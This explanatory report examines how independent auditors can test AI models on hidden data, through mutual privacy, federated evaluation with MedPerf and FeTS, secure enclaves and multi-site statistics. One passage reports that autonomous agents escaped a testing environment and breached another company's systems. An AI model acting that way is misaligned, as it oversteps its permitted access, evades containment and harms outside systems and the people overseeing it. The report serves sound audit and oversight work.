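# Can independent auditors evaluate AI systems on data they are not allowed to see?

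## What does it mean to audit an AI system on hidden data?

An AI audit is a test of an AI system by someone independent of the company that built it. The test needs material with known correct answers, such as exam questions, pictures or medical records. In an audit on hidden data, at least one party is not allowed to see something the test depends on. For example, the auditor may be barred from seeing the records, or the company from seeing the questions.

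Suppose a company has trained a model to outline tumours on brain scans, and several hospitals considering it ask an outside expert to report how well it works. The best test data are the scans in the hospitals' archives, on which radiologists have already outlined the tumours by hand. The hospitals are not allowed to release those scans to the company or the expert. The company will not give out copies of the model, because anyone with a copy could run it without paying or resell it. The expert must still report a figure for the model's performance and vouch for it.

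The expert is the *auditor*, the company is the *model owner*, and each hospital is a *data holder*. The model owner guards the *model weights*, the numbers (often many billions) that the model learned in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone with the weights can run the model. The scans and the radiologists' outlines together form a *test set*, and the model's *score* summarises how well it did on that set. For tumours, the score might measure how much the model's outlines overlap with the radiologists'. For a chatbot, it might be the share of questions answered correctly or of dangerous requests refused.

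A test score means little if test material was in the model's training data, because the score then overstates the model's ability. This is called *contamination*. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a contaminated model to a student who has peeked at the exam paper. Suppose a model would get a fraction $a$ of fresh questions right, a fraction $c$ of the test set has leaked into its training data, and it gets every leaked question right. Its measured score is then $c + (1-c)a$. With $a = 0.6$ and $c = 0.25$, the score is 0.70. An uncontaminated model with a true ability of 70% would score the same, so an auditor cannot detect contamination from the score alone.

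"Audit" can also mean something broader. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the word for a process in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information check a developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against standards. A test-set score is one piece of evidence in this kind of audit. Demand for such evidence is growing. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reported in December that AI labs had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

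### Who hides what from whom

Three arrangements cover most audits on hidden data.

| Arrangement | Who hides what | From whom | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Hidden records | A data holder hides its records | Everyone else, including the auditor | Hospitals test a tumour model on their own scans |
| (b) Hidden questions and weights | The auditor hides the test questions; the model owner hides the weights | Each other | A government institute tests a commercial chatbot |
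| (c) Hidden company files | The model owner hides its training data or logs | The auditor | Researchers study what a video site recommends |

Real cases mix them. In the brain-scan audit the hospitals hide records, and the company hides its weights as well.

Auditing a company on hidden data is awkward because the company under examination also holds the evidence. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes one solution, which the French video site Dailymotion tried in 2023. Using software from the nonprofit OpenMined, Dailymotion loaded a dataset onto a secure server. The dataset linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the site's algorithm recommended the video. Dailymotion gave outside researchers mock data so that they could write their code without the real data. The researchers proposed testing whether the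 algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos and submitted code to do so. Dailymotion read the proposal and let the code run. Without seeing the real data, the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

A cruder method is to invite investigators to work at the company's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They investigated seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

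Many auditors don't get even this much. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on data access for audits, cites earlier findings that investigators must make extraordinary efforts to get enough data for a thorough analysis. Brundage and colleagues place access to even part of a model's training data at the second of their four levels of assurance, which they consider above the best current practice.

### Why ordinary testing fails

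Auditors usually test a commercial model through the owner's interface, by sending in questions and reading the replies. Most outside evaluators have only this kind of access, according to Brundage and colleagues. It protects the model's weights but reveals the auditor's questions to the owner, because every question arrives on the owner's computers in plain text.

The owner can promise not to keep the test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", but an evaluator may be unable to confirm that the developer honours it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that test questions could also enter a later training run by accident, despite contracts and no-logging systems. Some test makers already plan for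 this risk. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, keep a "semi-private" set of questions for models they can reach only through an owner's interface. They used that set to test OpenAI's o3 model to avoid exposing their fully hidden set.

The owner could instead give the auditor the weights. This is easy with an open-weight model, which the auditor can download like anyone else. With a proprietary model, the owner would be handing over something that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, even by the estimates Bucknall and colleagues used in early 2025. The owner could not undo a leak, and a thief could run the model without the owner's safeguards. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark.

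The traditional way to test an AI system on hospital scans is to pool the records in one place, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the US health-privacy rules known as HIPAA both restrict when a hospital may pass on records that identify patients. Removing the names does not always help. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) give the example of an MRI image, from which it is very hard to remove personal information without losing what a cancer researcher needs. They add that people with enough other information can sometimes reverse the anonymisation of a dataset. The difficulty also arises outside medicine. NIST, the US standards agency, counts access to real-world or sensitive data as a challenge for AI evaluation generally, as evaluators increasingly try to predict how systems will behave in actual use.

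Each of these methods requires one party to take a risk on another's behaviour. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* makes the same point about model tests, where either the company puts its model at risk or the evaluator risks disclosing the test to the company.

### The case for mutual privacy

Bucknall and colleagues argued in March 2025 that proposals for safer audits should address the evaluator's secrets as well as the model owner's, which most had concentrated on. In their definition, $I_M$ is everything the owner knows and $I_E$ is everything the evaluator knows. The owner wants to keep $P_M \subset I_M$ from the evaluator, and the evaluator wants to keep $P_E \subset I_E$ from the owner. The evaluator also needs $R_E \subset I_M$, and the owner needs $R_M \subset I_E$. A privacy problem exists if either $P_M \cap R_E$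 or $P_E \cap R_M$ is non-empty, and it is *mutual* if both are.

Examples of things in $P_M \cap R_E$ are easy to find. Evaluators would like to see training data, the model's internal activity, and a version of the model without its safeguards to find out the worst it can do, but owners have commercial or safety reasons to refuse. A small example is the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator can use these to get a statistically solid result from far fewer runs, but an attacker can use them to work out details of the model's architecture.

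The other overlap, $P_E \cap R_M$, is less obvious. It arises because the owner needs assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and is not, for example, trying to extract the model. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator's inputs, which are the test questions. The argument seems to depend on this step. It also suggests a way to remove the overlap, because an owner that could get the assurance by other means would have no reason to see the questions.

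Evaluators have reasons to hide a test besides keeping future scores valid. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may contain dangerous material. The grading method can be worth hiding too. Volkswagen fitted some cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from cues such as steering wheel position. Bucknall and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that the company could not have done this so precisely without knowing the test procedure in detail.

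One objection to secret tests is that outsiders cannot judge the quality of questions they cannot read. Bucknall and colleagues find this objection compelling, and suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators, or that secrecy could vary with the sensitivity of the subject. Accreditation would help, but the public would have to trust the accrediting body instead of the test. Anthropic raised another objection after an outside audit of one of its models, saying it could have helped the auditors find concerning behaviour had it known more about their approach. However, the owner can tell the auditors more about the model without learning more about the test. The auditors may waste some time rediscovering what the owner already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think the gain in independence may well be worth it.

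How much the auditor's needs conflict with the owner's also depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the auditors' size, how many queries they could make and how much of the target model they could see. For estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditing network mattered more than access to the model's internals. That access was decisive when the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to some other input. Both results come from small classifiers trained on synthetic data, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to large commercial models. Still, they suggest that an auditor without the weights can sometimes compensate by making more queries, and that this works least well when the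 concern is that the owner is cheating.

### Privacy and veracity

That last worry needs its own guarantee. Trask and colleagues distinguish two ways a computer's operator can fail its users. The operator can look at data it should not see, which is a failure of *privacy*. Or it can pretend to run the program the user requested, run something else, and return a false result, which is a failure of *veracity*.

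An audit on hidden data must guarantee both privacy and veracity, and it can achieve one without the other. If a hospital tests the tumour model privately and telephones the score to the auditor, it protects its patients' privacy, but the auditor has only the hospital's word that it ran the right model, or any model. If the auditor instead watches every scan go through the model, the auditor can verify the test but the patients lose their privacy. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) describe a related difficulty they call the edit problem, in which the recipient of information cannot tell whether its holder altered it before passing it on. Dailymotion's researchers faced this problem because their code ran on whatever dataset the company had loaded. For future versions of the software, Beers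 and Toner list checks against an owner who deletes a model's logs or swaps in an unaudited model.

Veracity in this sense covers only the computation. If the radiologists outlined the tumours badly, a correct run of the agreed program will still return a misleading score.

### Deciding in advance who learns what

The general aim is called *structured transparency*. Trask and colleagues (2020) say that a system has it to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. An old example is the secret ballot, in which the public learns the totals but not how any individual voted. In one of the paper's modern examples, which is close to the brain-scan audit, a researcher learns how a neural network performs on a hospital's MRI scans while the hospital keeps the only copy.

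The paper divides the aim into five parts, which are easiest to follow in the hospital case:

- *Input privacy*: the model can process the scans without anyone else getting to see them.
- *Output privacy*: nobody can work back from the published score to a patient, which could happen if the report gave separate figures for very small groups.
- *Input verification*: the auditor can check that the scans came from the hospital they are supposed to have come from.
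- *Output verification*: the auditor can check that the score came from the agreed calculation. This is veracity under another name.
- *Flow governance*: everyone with a stake has a guarantee about who can change the rules.

Output privacy matters to model owners as well as patients. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, fearing that the findings could expose trade secrets.

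Handing everything to a neutral third party, which Bucknall and colleagues also consider, could achieve much of this. But the third party would then know more than anyone else involved, and somebody would have to oversee it. This is the *recursive oversight problem* described in the 2020 paper. The hope is that technical tools can let an auditor learn the result of a test, and that the test ran correctly, without seeing what went into it.

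The tools enforce whatever rules the parties give them, fair or not. Trask and colleagues warn that the people who design an information flow may have quite different ideals from the people it affects. In OpenMined's deployments up to 2025, the model owner could refuse any question. Beers and Toner want laws requiring owners to cooperate with important research they might prefer to decline.

There are three technical ways to test a model on hidden data. *Federated evaluation* sends the model to each data holder, runs it there and collects only the scores, as hospitals do with the MedPerf platform. A *secure enclave* is a hardware-isolated part of a computer where the model and the test can run together, hidden even from the machine's operator. Google and its partners used one in August 2026 for their *double-blind evaluation* of a Gemini model, in which the evaluators could not see the weights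 and Google could not see the questions. *Cryptographic computation* computes the score while the data stay encrypted, or while each party keeps its inputs private, but it requires considerably more computing or network traffic.

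## How do hospitals test a model without releasing patient records?

MedPerf is an open-source platform for federated evaluation, in which each hospital runs the model itself and releases only the scores. The nonprofit engineering consortium MLCommons maintains it. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons besides privacy law why hospitals hold on to their records. A hospital that shares them risks theft and public distrust, and pays to prepare the data, while the developer may collect most of any profit. The agreement to transfer the data can also take several months.

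### Four roles and three containers

MedPerf divides the work among four parties. A *benchmark committee* decides which clinical task to test, which patients to include, how experts should label the data and which scores to compute. The hospitals, called *data owners*, prepare and label their records and run the tests. The *model owner* supplies a trained model, and a *platform provider* such as MLCommons runs the server that connects everyone.

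The committee's job is closest to an auditor's, but it doesn't have to be independent. Its members can include regulators, clinicians, patient groups and a company that wants its own model evaluated. One organisation may also fill several roles.

The parties exchange software in *containers*. A container packages a program with everything it needs, so that it runs the same way on different computers. MedPerf uses three:

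- The *data preparation container* converts a hospital's records to a common format, checks them for errors and computes summary statistics.
- The *model container* takes the prepared data and returns predictions, such as tumour outlines.
- The *metrics container* compares the predictions with the experts' labels and writes the scores to a results file.

The committee supplies the first and third containers, so every hospital uses the same code to prepare its data and score the model, and the model owner does not evaluate its own model.

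### One model's path through MedPerf

Suppose the company from the brain-scan example wants several hospitals to test its tumour model. The committee has already registered the benchmark and a reference model that shows how a submission should work, and a MedPerf administrator has approved the benchmark. The company packs its model into a container, uploads it to an online registry such as DockerHub, registers the model with MedPerf, and asks to join the benchmark. This request starts a compatibility test, which runs the benchmark with the new model. If the model passes and the committee approves, the model joins the benchmark.

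Staff at each hospital prepare its scans by running the data preparation container, having experts outline the tumours, and checking that the dataset meets legal and ethical rules. *Running Evaluation (Web User Interface)* is a manual from the cooperative research group RANO (Response Assessment in Neuro-Oncology) for hospitals in FeTS 2.0, a large brain-tumour study on MedPerf. According to the manual, the software calculates some statistics and a *hash* of the dataset, a short string that would change if anyone altered the data. It shows both to the user, who must give permission before they are sent to the server. The hospital then runs a compatibility test using an initial model and its real records, and again confirms before anything is sent.

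Once the committee announces that the models are ready, the hospital's MedPerf software downloads the company's container and verifies it. Staff review the model for safety and approve the run. The model outlines the tumour on every scan, and the metrics container compares the results with the experts' outlines. A common measure for this is the Dice score,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

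where $A$ is the region the model marked and $B$ is the region the experts marked. The score is 1 if the two regions match exactly and 0 if they do not overlap.

The scores stay at the hospital until someone there reviews the results file and agrees to upload it. This protects patients, although it would also let a hospital withhold a score it disliked. The server combines the results it receives, and the committee's policy determines who may see them.

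| Item | Where it is kept | What the central server receives |
|---|---|---|
| Scans and experts' outlines | The hospital | A hash and summary statistics, if the hospital agrees |
| The model | An online registry, with a copy at each hospital | Instructions for finding, verifying and running it |
| The model's outlines | The hospital | Nothing |
| Scores | The hospital, until it approves their release | The approved results file |

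The server also records who ran which steps, so others can trace how a score came about. It never holds patient records or the model's code.

### Why scores reveal less than training updates

Federated *training* also leaves the records in the hospital, but it sends out far more information. *OpenFL* (Foley, Sheller and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works in software that Intel developed. A central computer sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it further on local records and returns the updated weights, which the central computer combines into a new model for the next round. The updated weights depend on the records in great detail, and *OpenFL* notes that data holders want assurance that nobody can extract their data from the weights.

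Karargyris and colleagues point out that scores generally contain orders of magnitude less information than the model weights sent back during training. If a dishonest model owner designed a container to spoil some of its outlines so that the hospital's average score encoded patient data, the score could carry little more than 13 bits, because an average between 0 and 1, reported to four decimal places, can take only 10,001 different values. A hospital training a model with 30 million weights, stored at 32 bits each, sends back 960 million bits in every round.

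A score can still reveal something about a patient. If a model averages 0.850 on 40 patients and 0.840 after the hospital adds one more, anyone who sees both averages can work out that the new patient scored $41 \times 0.840 - 40 \times 0.850 = 0.44$. They learn that the model did badly on that patient, perhaps because the tumour was unusual, but they don't see the scan. Uploading a score for each patient would reveal more than an average does, which is one reason for staff to read the results file before they release it.

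Evaluation also needs no live network connection between downloading the model and uploading the scores, whereas in federated training the hospital and the central computer must exchange weights in every round. As first set out in *MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021), the design required new code to run with no network access and only restricted access to the hospital's files. A container under those limits cannot send scans to its maker over the network, so the hospital only has to check the output file, which is much easier than monitoring a connection that stays open for days.

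### From pilots to FeTS 2.0

The 2023 paper reports four pilot studies. Two used public datasets, each standing in for a hospital, to test models that outline brain tumours and the pancreas. These showed that the software worked, but not whether hospitals would trust it with confidential records. The third used private videos of operations to test models that recognise the phase of surgery. The fourth ran MedPerf in the cloud on a public collection of chest X-rays.

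A much larger trial came from the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition for models that outline brain tumours. In 2022 the organisers used MedPerf to run 41 models at 32 hospitals on six continents.

Feedback from these teams was largely positive, but Karargyris and colleagues list three complaints. The documentation was too thin, which made extra work for users, and the developers have since rewritten it extensively. MedPerf gave so little information about each dataset that administrators had to inspect every pairing of model and dataset by hand before approving it. The error logs were so sparse that faults were hard to trace.

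FeTS 2.0 studies scans of patients already treated for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, whereas the original FeTS project studied scans taken before surgery. Duke University, Indiana University, RANO and MLCommons run FeTS 2.0 together, and MLCommons counted 51 participating institutions by August 2024. The study first trained a model by federated learning on 10,208 brain scans from 53 data sites on five continents. It then used MedPerf to evaluate the model on 1,568 scans at seven sites in North America and Europe, according to MLCommons' announcement of a browser interface for the platform. Evan Calabrese, the study's principal investigator, said the seven sites worked in their own time, across time zones, without live support. For the training phase, by contrast, RANO had asked hospitals to take part within a set two-week window.

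In the seven-site evaluation, Calabrese's team tested its own model on a benchmark that Calabrese set up, so it was not an independent audit. The procedure would have been much the same with an outsider in charge, so the study is good evidence that hospitals can carry it out. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the model owner and the tester have different interests.

The organisers of the next FeTS challenge, in 2027, plan to score entries on hidden data in a controlled simulator instead of using this procedure (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026, *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge*). Each simulated site stands for an institution. Entrants will compete on methods of federated training, which would be laborious to compare across dozens of real hospitals. The software, NVIDIA FLARE, can also run at independent sites, and the organisers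 mention this as a possible later step.

### What the test costs

Hospitals do most of the work before they receive the model. To join FeTS 2.0, a hospital had to find patients with a confirmed glioblastoma, select four types of MRI scan for each, and appoint a technical contact to process the images. RANO's *Federated Learning for Postoperative Segmentation of Treated glioblastoma (FL-PoST)* then asks the hospital to generate tumour outlines with existing models and correct them by hand.

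Labelling is expensive, and its quality varies. MLCommons reports that each institution has typically used its own expert, and that experts with different levels of experience produce inconsistent outlines. Organisers who pool their scans can control labelling more tightly. For example, 60 neuroradiologists outlined the glioma scans in the 2027 challenge using a common written protocol, and a senior colleague had to approve each outline. MLCommons is considering several remedies for federated studies, including a central pool of experts who would label scans remotely. That would improve consistency but let outsiders see the scans. Starting from automatic outlines saves time but may favour models that resemble the one that produced them.

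The computing is modest by comparison. RANO's manual estimates five to six minutes per scan for each model. For a hospital with 100 scans, the compatibility test should take about 10 hours and the study's remaining models about 33 hours more. At the same rate per scan, an average site in the seven-site evaluation, with 224 scans, would need roughly 20 hours per model. MLCommons says that MedPerf lets researchers evaluate several models through the same collaborators in hours instead of months, but that can only be true once the hospitals have prepared their data.

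Errors are hard to fix because the people who wrote the software cannot look at the data that caused them. According to MLCommons (2026), the committee in earlier studies sent each hospital one large container for all the data preparation. Some hospitals had types of data the developers did not expect, and others misread the instructions. The developers had to help them remotely, and after an error a hospital could not easily resume from the step where it had stopped. MedPerf now lets the committee chain several small containers together with Apache Airflow, a scheduling tool. Staff can restart from any step, the process pauses while a person checks the outlines, and the software sends regular progress reports to the server so that the committee can see which sites need help.

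Error logs are useful for debugging, but they can also leak data. RANO asks hospitals that cannot solve a problem themselves to email their log files to the developers. According to the *Submission Instructions* for TrackRAD2025, a medical-imaging competition, entrants can read the logs in a preliminary phase, but the organisers switch them off for the final test to avoid revealing test data. DRAGON, a leaderboard for clinical language processing, provides a synthetic dataset on which entrants can try out their containers and find errors earlier.

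The model owner also takes a risk, because every hospital that runs the container has a copy of the model. In 2021 Karargyris and colleagues expected federated evaluation to minimise the theft of intellectual property. Two years later they acknowledged that sending models to hospitals might create a different type of risk, and left stronger protection to future versions. A stolen model could also harm patients whose records the company used to train it, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model. MedPerf's standard terms are meant to forbid reverse engineering, but they cannot physically prevent someone from copying the model. In August, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that MedPerf can now run inside a secure enclave, which hides the model from the hospital as well.

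### Other ways to bring a model to the records

Other systems sent models to medical data before MedPerf. Synapse, a research platform run by the nonprofit Sage Bionetworks, has supported open biomedical competitions called DREAM challenges since 2007. *A Continuously Benchmarked and Crowdsourced Challenge for Rapid Development and Evaluation* (Yan, Schaffter and colleagues, 2021) describes one from the COVID-19 pandemic. Teams had to predict which patients would test positive, and which of those who tested positive as outpatients would be in hospital within 21 days. They developed their models with synthetic records and submitted them in containers. The organisers first ran each container on synthetic records in the cloud. If it worked, they moved it to a secure server at the University of Washington, which trained and tested the model on real patient records. Of the 90 teams that registered,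 26 made a valid submission.

Because only one health system was involved, the organisers had to prepare the data only once and could update it every few weeks. But a test at one health system cannot show how a model would perform at another.

The contest also showed that a hidden test set can become less reliable when teams submit repeatedly. Yan and colleagues scored each model by the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so guessing scores 0.5. The best score for predicting hospitalisation was 0.982 on the first, small dataset and 0.804 on later versions. The team that led on the first dataset had submitted several times in those four weeks, and Yan and colleagues warn of a high risk that its model had adapted to the quirks of that dataset. A team can learn about a test set from scores alone, so an auditor needs to limit the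 number of attempts or keep adding new patients.

To reduce the work of preparing data, members of a network called OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics) convert their records to a shared structure and vocabulary, the OMOP common data model, so that they can all run the same analysis code. In *Feasibility and evaluation of a large-scale external validation approach for patient-level prediction*, Reps, Williams and colleagues (2020) used the network to test five published models that predict strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. After rebuilding the models in OHDSI's software, they tested them on nine datasets from three countries within 60 days. Testing a published model on outside data often takes three years or more.

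A shared format cannot supply information that a hospital or insurer never recorded. Reps and colleagues had to leave out blood pressure and cholesterol, which insurance databases rarely contain, and they assumed that patients with no recorded smoking status had never smoked. They therefore tested weakened versions of the models that rely on these details.

They could rebuild the models only because the developers had published them. *Implementation of the COVID-19 Vulnerability Index Across an International Network*, an OHDSI study with data from six countries, notes that the index's developers built three models but reported only two, so no one else could validate the third. A container solves this problem because it lets a hospital run a model whose workings its owner has never published.

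### Language models and clinical notes

Clinical notes are a strong case for testing inside the hospital, because removing identifying details can also remove the information the model needs to find. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (2025) tested whether a language model could tell from a patient's notes that the patient had been living in a care facility. A note may mention the facility only by name, which de-identification would delete, so the study used the original notes from several health systems.

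For technical reasons, the researchers could not run the same version of the model at every site, and they tested only one model, which their institutions had approved for secure use. They thought the version differences were unlikely to explain much of the difference in scores between sites. Using different versions may be acceptable in a research study, but an auditor vouching for a particular model would need every site to run exactly that model.

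The owners of the leading commercial language models do not release their weights, so a hospital cannot download one in a container. Karargyris and colleagues suggest a container that forwards each record to the owner's interface, through a service that guarantees compliance with health-privacy law. The records would leave the hospital, and the test would need a network connection throughout. A hospital might accept this if it already used such a service for its patients' data, but it would lose the two main protections of federated evaluation.

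Even when a hospital can run a language model, the model may not be worth the money. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (2026) covers two US academic medical centres, where researchers predicted which emergency patients would come back and need admission. At Weill Cornell Medicine, a system based on a language model beat the best conventional method. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a simple statistical model that used only structured data, such as coded fields, predicted as well as the language model system at much lower cost. If Vanderbilt had relied on Weill Cornell's result, it might have paid more for a system that predicted no better.

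## What can be concluded when a model scores differently at each site?

Weill Cornell and Vanderbilt reached different conclusions about the same kind of system, and most tests run at several hospitals produce some disagreement. Part of it is chance, because a hospital that scored a model on 50 patients would have got a slightly different result with another 50. The rest is *site heterogeneity*, meaning real differences between data holders in patients, equipment, labels or practice that change a model's score. An auditor who sees only scores and a few summary statistics has to work out how much of the variation is real, what caused it, and what to tell a hospital that was not in the test.

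### What happened at 32 hospitals

Some of the best evidence comes from the 2022 FeTS challenge, which sent 41 brain-tumour models to 32 hospitals. It aimed to find algorithms that outline tumours reliably across different institutions, scanners, scan settings and populations (*The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge*, 2021). *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

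Only five of the models were entered in this part of the challenge. The organisers added 36 from BraTS 2021, an earlier competition that used the same training scans, from 1,251 patients at 23 sites. The test covered 2,625 other patients, more than four times as many as the BraTS test set. 24 of the 32 hospitals had contributed no training data.

Each model had to outline three regions. The *whole tumour* includes the surrounding swelling, the *tumour core* is roughly what a surgeon would remove, and the *enhancing tumour* is the part that brightens on a scan after an injection of contrast dye. For each region, the organisers computed a Dice score, which measures how much the model's outline overlaps with the reference outline, with 1 being a perfect match. They also measured the distance between the edges of the two outlines, which picks up local mistakes that barely affect the overlap.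 When human experts outline the same tumour, the Dice score between their outlines is about 0.83, averaged over the three regions.

Most models did well at most hospitals, and the top-ranked one usually had a median Dice score above 0.9. But scores fell at several hospitals, including 10, 11, 16 and 30, mostly on the tumour core and the enhancing tumour. The hospital averages fell only moderately, and the worst results were failures on individual patients. The organisers looked at examples of these failures among the scans they held centrally. Models had marked the effects of a different disease as tumour swelling, missed small bright spots separate from the main tumour, and labelled seemingly random patches as dead tissue.

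The top model also failed on some patients at hospitals that had supplied training scans, so a hospital's absence from the training data doesn't fully explain these failures. The leading models scored about the same at any one hospital, but their scores varied much more between hospitals, so a hospital with poor results would probably have gained little by switching to another leading model.

Hospitals in the FeTS network made their reference outlines by correcting automatic ones from models trained on BraTS data, which may have favoured the models under test. So a median score above 0.9 does not mean that the model outlines tumours better than experts do.

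The organisers also report that setting up the software took several weeks. Technical problems, including incompatible graphics processors, stopped five hospitals from running every model, and the organisers left four hospitals out of the ranking. For an auditor, the most serious problem was that the organisers had so little information about the patients and scans that they often could not find out why a hospital's scores were low.

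### What could cause a low score

Disease frequency is the easiest cause to check. Suppose a model raises an alert for 60% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. At a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, 40% of the alerts are correct. At a hospital where 2% have it, 11% are correct, even though the model is just as likely to flag patients with the disease, and those without it, as at the first hospital. If each hospital reports how many alerts were right and wrong, and how many patients without an alert had the disease, the auditor can separate this effect from a real change in the model's performance.

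An auditor can sometimes also tell when scores differ because the hospitals' patients differ. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* (Slachta, Halaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool called HD-GLIO had a Dice score of 0.86 on enhancing tumours larger than one cubic centimetre and 0.40 on smaller ones. If 90% of patients at one hospital and 60% at another had larger tumours, the tool would average about 0.81 at the first and 0.68 at the second. Separate scores for large and small tumours would reveal the reason, unless one group had so few patients that the hospital had to withhold its score or make it less precise.

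The effect of a scanner is harder to isolate. A hospital can report which machines it uses, but if all its scans come from one machine, nobody can separate the effect of that machine from the effect of everything else about the hospital. The same problem can arise with diseases. In the data for the 2027 FeTS challenge, Tang and colleagues report that 16 of the 26 training sites have only gliomas and two have only meningiomas. If a model did badly at the two meningioma sites, the cause might be the tumour type or something else about those hospitals, and the auditor would need sites with both tumour types to tell which.

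Labelling habits and errors in data preparation are the hardest to detect from outside. A low Dice score means that the model and the expert disagree, and either could be wrong. After the 2022 challenge, 16 institutions were able to share scans from 1,201 patients with the organisers. One organiser looked through them and found major errors in 125 cases (10.4%). Some were preparation errors, such as duplicate scans, misaligned images or faulty removal of the skull from the images. Others were bad outlines, including empty ones. In 43 cases the outline wrongly included blood in the enhancing tumour, probably because both can look bright on the scan. Another 46 cases may have involved tumour-core boundaries on which experts often differ, and the organisers did not count these as errors.

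Removing the faulty cases did not change the results significantly. Zenk and colleagues suggest this may be because the training scans contained the same kinds of error. That explanation is not very reassuring, because a model that has learned the experts' mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them.

Summary statistics can catch crude errors, such as empty outlines or duplicates, but they would not show that a radiologist had marked blood as tumour. A partial remedy is to rank the cases by how well a strong model agrees with the reference outline. When Zenk and colleagues did this, the lowest 20% contained 54.4% of the cases with major errors. A hospital could run this check itself and have a second expert review the lowest-ranked cases, without releasing any scans. The expert should correct wrong labels rather than delete the cases, because the lowest 20% will also include patients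 on whom the model really failed. The expert should also review a random sample of the other cases. Otherwise the hospital would mainly correct errors that lowered the model's score and leave those that raised it.

### Three ways to summarise five scores

Suppose five hospitals have tested a model, and the score is the percentage of cases it got right. The last two columns are for a later calculation.

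| Site | Cases | Score | Log-odds of score | Sampling variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 95% | 2.944 | 0.021 |
| B | 400 | 90% | 2.197 | 0.028 |
| C | 200 | 88% | 1.992 | 0.047 |
| D | 200 | 84% | 1.658 | 0.037 |
| E | 200 | 63% | 0.532 | 0.021 |

The model got 1,780 of the 2,000 cases right, so its *pooled score* is 89%. This is the right score for a health service whose patients are spread across these hospitals in the same proportions as the test cases. It depends heavily on how many cases each site supplied. If site A had tested 2,000 patients instead of 1,000, with the same 95% score, the pooled score would have been 91%, even though the model was no better at any site.

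The *site average*, 84%, is the expected score at one of these five hospitals picked at random. The FeTS organisers similarly gave each hospital equal weight when ranking models, so that the ones with many patients would not dominate. But a score from a handful of patients then counts as much as a score from hundreds. Tang and colleagues' training sites have between 4 and 542 cases each, and 19 of the 26 have fewer than 50.

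The *worst-site score*, the model's lowest score at any hospital in the test, is 63%. With 200 cases, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the gap between site E and the others. But the worst score is less informative when there are many small sites. Suppose a model's true score were 89% at each of 30 hospitals, and each hospital tested 40 patients. The worst score would still be around 78% by chance.

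An auditor should report all three, with the number of cases at each site. None of them is a forecast for a sixth hospital.

### The likely score at a new hospital

To make that forecast, statisticians use a *random-effects model*, which treats the tested hospitals as a sample from a larger population of hospitals. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, write it as

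$$Y_i \sim N(\mu_i, S_i^2), \qquad \mu_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2).$$

Here $Y_i$ is the model's measured score at site $i$, and $\mu_i$ is the score it would get there with unlimited patients. The sampling variance $S_i^2$ shrinks as the site tests more patients. The average of $\mu_i$ over all hospitals is $\mu$, and the *between-site variance* $\tau^2$ measures how much $\mu_i$ differs between hospitals, which does not depend on how many patients they test.

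The calculation works better on *log-odds*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, than on percentages, where the upper limit for a new hospital in this example would be about 127%. Snell and colleagues also recommend log-odds for a common measure of how well a model ranks patients, because in their simulations the measure's true values across sites came closer to the bell curve that the calculation assumes. For a proportion $p$ from $n$ cases, the sampling variance of the log-odds is roughly $1/(np(1-p))$.

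The five log-odds have a mean of 1.865 and a variance of 0.778. Subtracting the average sampling variance of 0.031 leaves an estimate of $\hat\tau^2 = 0.747$, so nearly all the variation reflects real differences between sites.

The *prediction interval* gives a range for the true score at a new but similar hospital:

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + SE(\hat\mu)^2}$$

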